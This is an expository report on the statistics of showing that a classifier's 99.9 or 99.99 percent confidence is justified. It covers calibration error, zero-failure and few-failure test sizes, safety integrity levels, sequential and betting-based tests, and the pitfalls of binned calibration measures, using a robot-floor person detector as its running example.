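# How many labelled examples it takes to show that 99.9 or 99.99 percent confidence is justified

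## What a report of 99.9 percent confidence claims

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, or X-rays into healthy and diseased. A detector is a classifier that looks for one particular thing. Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, and it is often very high. Anyone who wants to rely on these answers without checking each one needs to know whether the answers marked 99.9 percent are right that often. The direct way to find out is to run the classifier on labelled examples, which are inputs whose correct category someone has already established, and count how many of the answers marked 99.9 percent are right. Errors at that level are so rare that the sample has to be large, which causes most of the difficulty.

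One detector serves as the example throughout. A camera monitors the floor around an industrial robot, and the detector labels each image "person" or "clear". It labels 100,000 images and reports at least 99.9 percent confidence on 20,000 of them.

### From a score to a probability

A neural network computes a raw score for each category. A final step, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The category with the largest result becomes the label, and that result is the reported confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) treats it as the probability that the label is correct.

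With two categories, a reported confidence of 99.9 percent means only that one raw score exceeds the other by about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 999. For 99.99 percent the gap is about 9.2. The arithmetic does not ensure that predictions with a gap of 6.9 are wrong one time in a thousand. Training moves the scores in roughly the right direction, but it can move them too far. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the penalty that training minimises by becoming more confident.

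Calibration is agreement between reported confidence and the share of outputs that are correct. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if

P(label is correct | reported confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 outputs it gives at 0.8 confidence should be right. Calibration describes groups of outputs, since any single label is either right or wrong. A calibrated model can still be useless, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of one that receives equal numbers of dogs and cats and outputs 0.5 every time. A detector could likewise be calibrated and never report 99.9 percent confidence.

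The top band is the set of outputs whose reported confidence is at or above a stated level. In the example, it contains the outputs for 20,000 images. The error rate is the share of top-band outputs that are wrong under the conditions in which the detector will be used. The target is the largest error rate that the claim allows, which is 0.001 for 99.9 percent confidence (20 wrong labels in 20,000) and 0.0001 for 99.99 percent (2 in 20,000).

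The usual summary of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), is not very sensitive to errors in this band. ECE is the average gap between reported confidence and accuracy over all outputs, normally computed by grouping similar scores. Suppose the robot's detector gets 200 top-band images wrong instead of 20, ten times as many as 99.9 percent confidence implies. The gap in that band is then about 0.009, but because the band holds a fifth of the images, the fault adds only about 0.0018 to the ECE. For comparison, the best average ECE in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a study of models that screen content for safety, was 0.0875.

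That study therefore also measures the share of all test examples that a model gets wrong with more than 90 percent confidence. This is closer to the top-band error rate, but it is a share of all test examples rather than of those in the band. Twenty confident errors are 0.001 of the 20,000 images in the robot detector's top band and 0.0002 of all 100,000 images, so a reader needs to know the size of the band to compare the two rates.

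### At most 0.1 percent, or about 0.1 percent

A report of 99.9 percent confidence can mean that a detector is wrong at most 0.1 percent of the time or that it is wrong about 0.1 percent of the time, and the two claims need different amounts of data. A detector satisfies the first, an upper bound on the error rate, if it makes 2 errors in 20,000 or none. The second requires accuracy to match the reported confidence, so a detector that hardly ever errs fails it by being underconfident, meaning that it is right more often than it reports.

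A model's age or accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is overconfident or underconfident. In 2017 the typical finding was overconfidence, and Guo and colleagues showed a 110-layer image network whose average confidence was well above its accuracy. Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found families of networks that were both accurate and well calibrated. Then Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer image models and found them systematically underconfident on familiar kinds of image. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2 against 81.8 percent) but had a much larger ECE (0.094 against 0.038). All of these results are averages over every score, and a model that is underconfident on average can still be overconfident at its highest scores.

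For a safety claim, the bound is usually what matters, and Hekler and colleagues note that cautious predictions may be preferable in medicine. But if the robot's detector is underconfident, many images that warrant 99.9 percent confidence get a lower number, and a person has to check them or the robot has to stop. A match between confidence and accuracy also matters to anyone who uses the reported confidence in a further calculation, such as the expected cost of an accident.

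The match takes more data because the evidence has to exclude error rates that are too low as well as those that are too high. A long run of images without an error can support the bound but not the match, since a detector that never errs would produce the same run. Even labelling the entire top band would test the match only roughly. If the true error rate is exactly 0.001, the number of errors in 20,000 images will fall between 12 and 29 about 95 percent of the time by chance alone.

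The top band runs from 99.9 to 100 percent, so the average reported confidence inside it is higher than 99.9 percent. If that average is 99.97 percent, a calibrated detector should make about 6 errors in 20,000 examples from the band. The bound limits the error rate to 0.1 percent, set by the band's lower edge, whereas the match requires an error rate of about 0.03 percent, set by the average confidence.

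### Confidence in the test

Statisticians use the word confidence in a different sense, and a sentence like "we have 95 percent confidence that outputs with 99.9 percent confidence are right" uses both. The 99.9 percent is the detector's output for one image, while the 95 percent applies to a test of the detector.

Suppose the test draws 1,000 images at random from the top band and passes the detector only if all 1,000 labels are right. A detector with a true error rate of 0.002 passes with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5 percent. At 0.001 the chance is 36.8 percent, and at 0.0001 it is 90.5 percent. *Reliability Test Planning Guidance*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), recommends plotting the chance of passing against the true error rate before deciding how long a test should be. Among detectors that miss the 0.001 target, one with an error rate barely above 0.001 has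 the best chance of passing, just under 36.8 percent. Statistical confidence is one minus that largest chance, so this test gives 63.2 percent confidence.

Reliability engineers call the 36.8 percent the consumer's risk, the chance that the customer accepts bad equipment. The producer runs the opposite risk, that the customer rejects good equipment. Even a detector ten times better than the target fails this test 9.5 percent of the time. According to SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a British reliability manual, only an infinitely long test would remove both risks, so the confidence level is a choice. A test-planning standard from ASTM, the standards organisation, lists 99, 95, 90 and 63.2 percent as common values. This report uses 95 percent unless it gives another figure. Reaching that level for a 0.001 target takes thousands of images.

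For the same data, a stricter target lowers the statistical confidence that the target is met. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) calculates this for an alarm threshold set at the highest score among 150 normal units. Those units give 95.17 percent statistical confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 2 percent, but only 77.85 percent that it is at most 1 percent.

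Strictly, the 95 percent means that software that misses the target would pass the test at most one time in 20. Even specialists describe it loosely. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the required property. But the chance that a particular detector meets its target after passing also depends on how plausible that was before the test. If nearly every detector tested is bad, many of those that pass will be bad too.

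### Three conditions

The calculation above treats the test as repeated tosses of one biased coin, but a fixed detector that handles each image afresh always gives the same answer to the same image. For Ladkin and Littlewood, the randomness comes from which inputs arrive. They define the probability of failure on demand as the probability that a program is wrong on an input drawn at random from the distribution of inputs in use. Software engineers describe that distribution with an operational profile, which lists how often each kind of input occurs. The error rate therefore depends on both the detector and the profile. Moving the camera to a darker hall changes the error rate, even though the program is the same.

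The coin model applies only if the test images are drawn independently, so that, given the error rate, the result on one image doesn't help predict the result on another. Video frames often violate this condition. If the detector misses a crouching worker in one frame, it will probably miss the same worker in the next nine, so 20 errors may come from two incidents.

The labels must also be correct. Ladkin and Littlewood call this perfect failure detection, meaning that every failure is recorded and nothing else is recorded as a failure. People who mislabel one image in 500 make twice as many mistakes as a detector that just meets an error target of 0.001. Some images, such as one with a sleeve at the edge of the frame, have no single right label. According to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), the standard methods for correcting a model's confidence all assume that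 each example has exactly one correct category.

Finally, the test inputs must follow the operational profile. In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, failures made up 75 percent of the data used to calibrate the classifier but 14 percent of one test set, and the reported probabilities on that test set were clearly off. Recalibrating a model does not keep it calibrated when its inputs change greatly. Hekler and colleagues recalibrated image models on ordinary photographs and then tested them on heavily corrupted ones. For one model, EVA, the ECE was worse with every correction method than with none.

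Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical, not merely similar. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a specific combination of inputs switches on and in which the critical function routinely fails. If that combination is missing from the operating records, a new user whose inputs differ only by including it would see failures that the statistics did not predict. This strictness is easy to justify at a target error rate of 0.001. If one kind of image makes up a thousandth of the top band in real use, never appears in the test, and is always misclassified by the detector, it is enough to produce an error rate of 0.001 even if the detector makes no other errors.

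### Why anyone asks for 99.9 or 99.99 percent

Targets of this size are much older than neural networks. The main international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL), each with a band of permitted failure rates. A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, such as stopping a robot when somebody comes near. Rausand's lecture slides in *Reliability of Safety Systems* give the bands as follows. The last column restates the second as a success rate.

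| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous demand | Share of demands that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 90 to 99 percent |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 99 to 99.9 percent |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 99.9 to 99.99 percent |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 99.99 to 99.999 percent |

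On this scale, 99.9 percent is the threshold for SIL 3 and 99.99 percent is the threshold for SIL 4. The required level depends on the risk. If a plant needs an emergency shutdown about once a year, and its owners can tolerate one failed shutdown in a thousand years, the shutdown system can fail on at most one demand in a thousand.

The top-band error rate can differ from the probability of failure on demand, because a demand on the robot's detector is a person in view. Suppose 19,000 of the 20,000 top-band images show an empty floor, 1,000 show a person, and all 20 errors are missed people. The band's error rate is 0.001, as the claim requires, but the detector has missed 2 percent of the people in the band, which is in the SIL 1 range. The on-demand column also applies only where demands come at most once a year. If somebody approaches the robot ten times a day and the detector misses one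 approach in a thousand, the rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, some 40 times the upper limit of SIL 1.

The second edition of the standard, from 2010, is in force. Voting on the third closed in November (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps 10⁻⁵ as the lowest failure probability that anyone may claim for a single system responding to occasional demands. The stated reason is that this is about what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. The draft covers one class of AI software directly and a second only with extra requirements from a separate specification.

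The draft also acknowledges that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, which result from design faults. Most of a detector's wrong labels are systematic failures. The standard instead lets manufacturers claim the target figure once they have met all its requirements for designing and building the system. Ladkin and Littlewood found the same arrangement in the 2010 edition, which recommends software development methods but does not require anyone to demonstrate the resulting reliability. They knew of very few cases in which a developer had demonstrated it to an assessor's satisfaction, and thought developers should do so routinely.

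## Counting errors: the smallest sample that can support the claim

The shortest test that can support a claim of 99.9 percent is a zero-failure test, which the detector passes only if it makes no errors on a number of examples fixed in advance. The 1,000-image test of the robot's detector was a zero-failure test, and it gave 63.2 percent statistical confidence. Reaching 95 percent takes about 3,000 images. The test needs even more if it has to tolerate a few errors, cover several conditions, or show that accuracy matches the reported confidence.

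### Tests that allow no errors

A detector with error rate *p* labels one image correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independently drawn images with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent statistical confidence, a detector that just misses the target must have at most a 5 percent chance of passing:

(1 − target)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the smallest sample:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − target)

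For a target of 0.001 this is 2.9957 / 0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 images. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same number for software that reads amounts and identifiers from financial documents.

| Claim | Target | Examples without error, 95 percent statistical confidence | Examples without error, 99 percent statistical confidence |
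|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9 percent | 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99 percent | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 99.999 percent | 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

When the target is small, ln(1 − target) is almost exactly −target, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the sample needed is about 3 divided by the target. This is the rule of three. Equivalently, after *n* examples without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. If the robot's detector got all 20,000 images in its top band right, the upper bound would be 0.00015, which supports a claim of 99.9 percent but not 99.99 percent.

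Doctors know the rule from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, traces it back to 1975 in the medical literature. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations could still have a death rate of 1 percent. The rule is slightly too cautious for very small samples. Iyer (2015), a statistician at the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of ten trials without an error, where the rule gives a bound of 30 percent and the exact bound is 26 percent.

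The upper bound is not an estimate of the error rate. Drug regulators use 3/*n* to assign a frequency to some side effects that did not appear in the trials, and the drug safety guide warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. Likewise, a small test gives a high bound even when the detector is excellent.

Raising the statistical confidence enlarges the sample much less than adding a nine to the claim, which multiplies the sample by ten. Moving from 95 to 99 percent confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6, which adds about half to the sample, and 99.9 percent confidence uses 6.9.

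Tests of this length do happen. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes one for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility company volunteered to demonstrate a probability of failure on demand of at most 0.001. The plan was to run 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99 percent statistical confidence.

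Some tests of AI models are much shorter. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined sets of prompts designed to make a language model produce harmful output. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, which is enough to support a claim that the model produces harmful output on at most 1 percent of such prompts, since that takes 299. But a model that produces harmful output on one prompt in a thousand would still have a 59 percent chance of producing none on all 520.

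### Tests that allow a few errors

A zero-failure test needs the fewest examples, but good detectors often fail it. With 2,995 images and a target error rate of 0.001, a detector with a true error rate of 0.0005 has only a 22 percent chance of passing. A detector that is right 99.99 percent of the time has a 74 percent chance, so it would still fail this test for 99.9 percent about one time in four. Statisticians call the chance that a good system passes the power of the test.

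A single error in 2,995 images is more typical of a good detector than of a bad one. A detector with half the target error rate makes exactly one error 33.5 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a detector at the target rate, which usually makes more. Kaur derives the general result that a single failure is evidence for the better of two models if the test is long enough that the worse one would probably fail several times.

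Testers can therefore allow some errors, provided that they enlarge the sample and fix the allowance in advance. If a detector has error rate *p*, the probability of at most *k* errors in *n* independent examples is

P(at most *k* errors) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* from 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* examples out of *n*. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent. With *k* = 0 the sum has only one term, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the bound is the one from the zero-failure test. For small targets, the sample is about 4.74 divided by the target if the test allows one error, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three.

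| Errors allowed | Examples for a 0.001 target | Examples for a 0.0001 target | Chance of passing at half the target | Chance of passing at a tenth of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 22 percent | 74 percent |
| 1 | 4,742 | 47,437 | 31 percent | 92 percent |
| 2 | 6,294 | 62,956 | 39 percent | 97 percent |
| 3 | 7,752 | 77,535 | 46 percent | 99 percent |

All four tests give 95 percent statistical confidence. The sample grows in much the same way for looser targets. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests programs that learn by trial and error to control simulated robots, calculates that showing a failure rate of at most 5 percent with 90 percent statistical confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

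Allowing one error is worthwhile when a detector is much better than its target. It adds 58 percent to the sample but cuts the chance of an undeserved failure from 26 to 8 percent. A manufacturer whose detector is right 99.99 percent of the time would therefore probably succeed in supporting a claim of 99.9 percent with about 4,740 images. Supporting a claim of 99.99 percent for the same detector would take at least 29,956 images and would probably fail, because the detector is no better than the target and would make about three errors in that many images.

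A detector that is only twice as good as its target needs a far longer test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report on testing automatic trains, gives a formula for the sample that controls both risks at once. With *t* for the target and *p* for the true error rate, it is

*n* ≥ (*a* √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *b* √(*t*(1 − *t*)))² / (*t* − *p*)²

The constant *a* depends on how often the testers are willing to reject the good detector, and *b* on how often they are willing to pass a bad one. At 10 percent for the first, *a* is 1.28, and at 5 percent for the second, *b* is 1.645. With a target of 0.001 and a true error rate of 0.0005, the formula gives about 26,000 images, nearly nine times the minimum. Most of the increase comes from the denominator. As the true error rate approaches the target, the difference between them shrinks towards zero, so the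 sample grows without limit.

### Showing that accuracy matches confidence

To show that a detector is wrong about 0.1 percent of the time, testers have to find enough errors to estimate that rate precisely. If a test is expected to find *k* errors, the actual number typically differs from *k* by about √*k*, which is a fraction 1/√*k* of the total. At 95 percent statistical confidence, the margin is 1.96/√*k*. With 20 errors, that is about 44 percent of the estimated error rate.

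The rule of 30, a common guide for planning such tests, comes from speech research. *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues, 2000) proposed that a test must contain at least 30 errors to give 90 percent confidence that the true error rate is within 30 percent of the observed one. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) gives the example of a fingerprint or face recognition system that makes 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials. Its observed error rate is 1 percent, so we can be 90 percent confident that its true error rate is between 0.7 and 1.3 percent. At an error rate of 0.001, a test needs about 30,000 examples to produce 30 errors, ten times as many as the zero-failure test. At 0.0001, it needs about 300,000.

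A margin of 30 percent is too wide to reliably distinguish a detector that is right 99.9 percent of the time from one that is right 99.88 percent of the time. A margin of 10 percent at 95 percent statistical confidence requires (1.96/0.1)², or about 384, errors. Iyer obtains 386 from a slightly different equation, and 1,550 for a margin of 5 percent. Collecting 384 errors takes about 384,000 examples at an error rate of 0.001 and 3.84 million at 0.0001.

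The robot's detector could need even more images. If its average reported confidence in the top band is 99.97 percent, the error rate to confirm is 0.0003, and collecting 384 errors would take about 1.3 million top-band images. These figures are for a single band, and testing calibration over many score levels requires other methods.

Iyer warns against reading the rule of 30 as an instruction to keep testing until 30 errors appear, because testers then cannot know in advance how many examples they will need. They should instead divide 30 by the error rate they expect and plan to test that many examples. If the detector is better than expected, they will find fewer errors and their estimate will be less precise relative to the error rate, but the upper bound on that rate will be lower.

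### What multiplies the total

All the sample sizes above count only examples from the top band, where the robot's detector puts just a fifth of its images. If the testers label images drawn at random from everything the camera records, a zero-failure test of the 99.99 percent claim needs about 150,000 labels instead of 29,956. They can avoid most of that labelling by running the detector first and labelling only the images on which it reports at least 99.9 percent confidence. They still have to collect about 150,000 images, and an existing labelled data set has to be that large to contain enough top-band images.

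Running the detector first helps less if the claim concerns missed people. To show that the detector misses at most one in a thousand of the top-band images that contain a person, the testers need 2,995 such images. If 1,000 in every 20,000 top-band images show a person, they would have to examine about 60,000 top-band images, out of 300,000 images in total, to find that many. They can't use the detector's label to pick out these images, because the errors at issue are people it has labelled "clear".

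Testing each condition separately also multiplies the number of examples needed. An overall error rate can hide a serious weakness, as Wiesbrock illustrates with an obstacle detector for trains that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses people with dark skin at twice that rate and people with light skin at far below it. If the two groups are equally common, the average still meets the requirement. Claiming that the target holds for each group therefore requires testing each group separately. For a robot that works in ten kinds of lighting, ten zero-failure tests at a target error rate of 0.001 take 29,950 images, about as many as a single test of the 99.99 percent claim.

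Ten tests also give ten opportunities for a false pass. If the detector just misses the target in every kind of lighting, the chance that it passes at least one of ten independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* similarly notes that separate 95 percent bounds for amounts, currencies and dates do not give 95 percent confidence in all three together. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted probability of a false pass by the number of tests. Each of the ten tests must then have a 99.5 percent chance of rejecting a detector that just misses the target. This takes 5,296 images without an error per test instead of 2,995, or 52,960 in all.

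The testers need this correction if the manufacturer will approve the robot for each kind of lighting in which it passes, because every false pass then leads to a false approval. They don't need it if the robot must pass all ten tests before going into use. A detector that falls short of the target in even one kind of lighting would then have to pass the test for that lighting to be approved, which happens at most 5 percent of the time.

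Requiring ten passes, however, makes it much harder for a good detector to succeed. A detector with a tenth of the target error rate has a 74 percent chance of passing each zero-failure test of 2,995 images, but only a 5 percent chance of passing all ten. Allowing three errors per test, with 7,752 images each, raises its chance of passing all ten to 92 percent. A realistic plan for ten conditions therefore takes about 77,500 top-band images, even for a detector this good.

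Choosing the edge of the top band also takes data. If testers try several confidence thresholds and keep one that produces no errors, they have selected a lucky result and need new data to test it. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, calculated how much data both steps need for a detector that finds cars in laser scans. For a target of 0.01, each driving condition needs at least 299 independent scans to select a threshold and another 368 to test it. The second number is larger because they split the 5 percent error probability between an upper and a lower bound. For a target of 0.001, selection alone takes 2,995 scans. None of their conditions had that many, so they could not select a threshold for that target.

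### Stopping early and carrying on

All these calculations assume that the testers follow their original plan. Suppose they plan to test 2,995 images with no errors allowed, and the detector gets image 1,800 wrong. A test that allows one error takes 4,742 images, so they might continue to that number and pass the detector if it makes no further errors.

Extending the test after an error gives a bad detector another chance to pass. A detector that just misses the 0.001 target has a 5 percent chance of making no errors in the first 2,995 images. It has another 2.6 percent chance of making one error in those images and none in the next 1,747. Its total chance of passing is therefore 7.6 percent, which lowers the statistical confidence from 95 percent to 92.4 percent. If the testers would also extend the test to 6,294 images after a second error, the chance of passing rises to 9.4 percent. With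 no limit on extensions, such a detector would almost certainly pass eventually.

Restarting the test from zero after a failure has the same defect. Littlewood and Wright point out that any system, whatever its true failure probability, will eventually pass if its owners keep repeating the test. A detector whose error rate is just above the target passes a 2,995-image test one time in 20 and is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts.

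A failure in the reactor test would have led to a repair and another test. Littlewood and Wright propose counting the failure against the repaired software when setting the length of the next test, because an early failure is also evidence that the developers did poor work. If the failure comes on demand 1,000, the next test needs 5,635 demands without a failure. This is more than repeating the original 4,603 demands, which a regulator might consider strict because it gives no credit for earlier successes. Only 2,033 are needed if the failure comes on the last demand of the first test.

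Their rule treats every failure probability as equally plausible before the test and calculates how plausible each one is afterwards. The result does not depend on when the testers decided to stop, but the chance of passing a bad system does. If the repair changed nothing, a system that just misses the target would pass the first or second test about 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent under the original plan. The rule also assumes that a repair never makes the software worse. That assumption is hard to defend for a neural network because, as Wiesbrock notes, developers cannot locate and fix the fault behind a single wrong answer. They have to retrain the network, which can change its output on any image.

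Testers can keep the option of continuing by including it in the plan from the start. For example, they could pass the detector if it makes no errors in 3,688 images, or one error in those images and none in the next 1,304. A detector that just misses the 0.001 target passes 5 percent of the time, so the statistical confidence is 95 percent. A detector whose error rate is a tenth of the target passes 92 percent of the time, as it does in the fixed test of 4,742 images, and 69 percent of the time it needs only 3,688. The drawback is that the test can be longer in the other cases, up to 4,992 images.

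Anytime-valid tests let the testers look at the results after every image and stop whenever they like. They use a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds, one for each sample size. As *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains, an ordinary 95 percent bound has a 95 percent chance of being correct at one sample size chosen in advance, whereas the bounds in a 95 percent confidence sequence have a 95 percent chance of all being correct. The guarantee therefore holds whenever and for whatever reason the testers stop.

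Some confidence sequences are far too loose for rare errors. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns false statements by language models, adds this margin to the observed error rate after *n* examples:

√( ln(2 log₂(2*n*) / 0.05) / (2*n*) )

Even if the detector made no errors, the margin would not fall to 0.001 until about 3.4 million images. The formula comes from an inequality that holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, and it does not account for the fact that the count of a rare event varies much less than the count of a common one.

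Sequences based on betting do much better. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 euro and, before each image, bets that the detector will label it correctly. The odds are fair if the detector's error rate equals the target. Suppose the target is 0.001 and the stakes are suited to a detector with an error rate of 0.0001. Each correct label then multiplies the gambler's money by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each error divides it by 10. If the detector's error rate is above the target, the money does not grow on average. In that case, by a theorem the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. The testers can therefore pass the detector with 95 percent statistical confidence as soon as the gambler has 20 euros.

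A detector that makes no errors passes this test after 3,327 images, 11 percent more than in the zero-failure test. One error extends the test to about 5,900 images, and two extend it to about 8,400. A detector whose error rate is a tenth of the target passes after about 4,500 images on average, if the testers set no limit on the number of images. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) similarly concludes that anytime-valid bounds raise the number of examples by only a small factor. Its target is one failure in a billion, for which a zero-failure test takes 3 billion runs of the program.

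The right stakes depend on the detector's error rate, however. A detector with half the target error rate makes an error about every 2,000 images. If each error divides the gambler's money by ten, the detector will probably never pass, because the money grows only about sixfold between errors. With lower stakes, where each error halves the money, the detector passes after about 19,500 images on average. A fixed-size test needs about 26,000 images to pass the same detector 90 percent of the time.

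Testers who do not know how good the detector is can adjust the stakes as they go. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets them from the average of the results so far, and identifies this as the main difference from Abraham Wald's classical sequential test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar bet to limit the chance of failures that testing has not yet revealed.

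A betting test can be stopped at any time, but it must meet other conditions. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) applies such a test to robot control programs. Its proof requires independent draws, stakes chosen before each result is known, and a program that stays fixed during the test and is never trained on the test data. If the developers retrain the robot's detector after an error, the gambler has to start again with 1 euro and new images.

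## Testing calibration across the whole range of scores

Counting errors in the top band treats an image scored at 99.9 percent the same as one scored at 99.999 percent. Calibration tests use the individual scores, usually across the whole range of confidence, and a few dozen labels can be enough to show that a model is badly overconfident. Near 100 percent, however, errors that would invalidate a safety claim barely change the usual measures.

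### What ECE averages away

To compute ECE, researchers sort labelled examples into bins by reported confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of examples in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|, summed over all bins.

The most popular version has 15 bins of equal width, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020). The highest bin runs from 93.3 to 100 percent, so an image scored at 94 percent falls in the same bin as one scored at 99.99 percent.

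Suppose the robot's detector reports 99.99 percent on all 20,000 images in its top band and gets 200 of them wrong, 100 times as many as that score implies. This overconfidence adds at most 0.002 to the ECE, as in the earlier example with 200 errors. Even if the detector gave every image this score and got 1 percent of them wrong, the ECE would be 0.0099. An overconfident group of outputs cannot add more to the ECE than its error rate.

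The shared bin can also hide the fault completely. Suppose the detector scores another 10,000 images at 95 percent and gets 302 of them wrong instead of the expected 500. Across the bin, the scores predict 502 errors (2 plus 500) and the detector makes 502 (200 plus 302), so the gap is zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that averaging within bins can only lower the measured calibration error. For any fixed set of bins, they could construct a model that looks perfectly calibrated but has a true calibration error of at least 0.49. In practice, an image network measured with 15 bins seemed to have a calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the real figure was at least twice as high.

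Finer bins reduce this cancellation but leave fewer examples in each bin, which biases ECE upward. ECE counts every gap as positive, whether accuracy is too high or too low, so chance deviations add up. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 examples each time, and found that the standard ECE was systematically well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. The same bias appears in the top band. If a perfectly calibrated detector has an error rate of 0.001, tests on 1,000 images will show an average gap of about 0.0007, nearly three-quarters of the error rate itself. With 30,000 images, the average gap falls to 0.00015.

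Roelofs and colleagues recommended bins with equal numbers of examples, and estimators that correct for the bias. Equal numbers would help with the robot's detector. Splitting 100,000 images into fifteen such bins puts about 6,667 in each, so the top three bins cover the 20,000 images in the top band. But if the average confidence in that band is 99.97 percent, a calibrated detector would make only about two errors per bin.

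An older method called histogram binning makes calibration easier to measure by replacing every score in a bin with the accuracy observed in that bin, so that the model can report only a few different values. Kumar and colleagues calculated that this takes a number of labelled examples proportional to *B*/δ², where *B* is the number of bins and δ is the acceptable calibration error. They proposed fitting a smooth curve to the scores before binning them, which reduces the number to about 1/δ² + *B*. If constants are ignored, histogram binning takes 10 million examples for ten bins and a calibration error of 0.001, while the newer method takes 1 million.

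Those rates allow for outcomes as variable as coin tosses, but rare errors vary much less. At an error rate of 0.001, about 4,000 examples per bin are enough to measure the rate with a typical error of half its value. With too few examples, histogram binning gives absurd results at the top of the range, such as replacing the scores in a bin with 100 percent because its 1,000 examples contain no errors.

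### Predicted and observed errors

A simpler test needs no bins. A confidence score of 99.9 percent on an image implies a 0.1 percent chance of error. Testers can add up these chances over all the images to get the number of errors the detector's scores predict, then compare it with the number they observe.

For example, 10,000 outputs with an average confidence of 99.95 percent should contain about 5 errors if the scores are right. If the images are also independent draws, 12 or more errors would occur by chance only about 0.5 percent of the time, so 12 errors are strong evidence of overconfidence. Testers who accept a 5 percent risk of wrongly rejecting a calibrated detector can reject it at 10 or more errors.

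This pooled test detects large faults easily but often misses smaller ones. A detector that makes three times as many errors as its scores predict would reach the limit of 10 errors 93 percent of the time, but one that makes twice as many would reach it only 54 percent of the time. Catching the second detector 95 percent of the time requires enough outputs for the scores to predict about 17 errors, which is 34,000 outputs at this average confidence.

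Pooling also lets overconfidence in one part of the band cancel underconfidence in another. Suppose the robot's top band consists of 5,000 images with an average confidence of 99.91 percent and 15,000 with an average of 99.99 percent. If the scores are calibrated, the expected number of errors is 4.5 in the smaller group and 1.5 in the larger, or 6 in total. If the detector makes no errors in the smaller group and 6 in the larger, the total is exactly as expected. But with calibrated scores, the larger group would have 6 or more errors less than 0.5 percent of the time. Its observed error rate is 0.0004, four times the rate implied by its average confidence.

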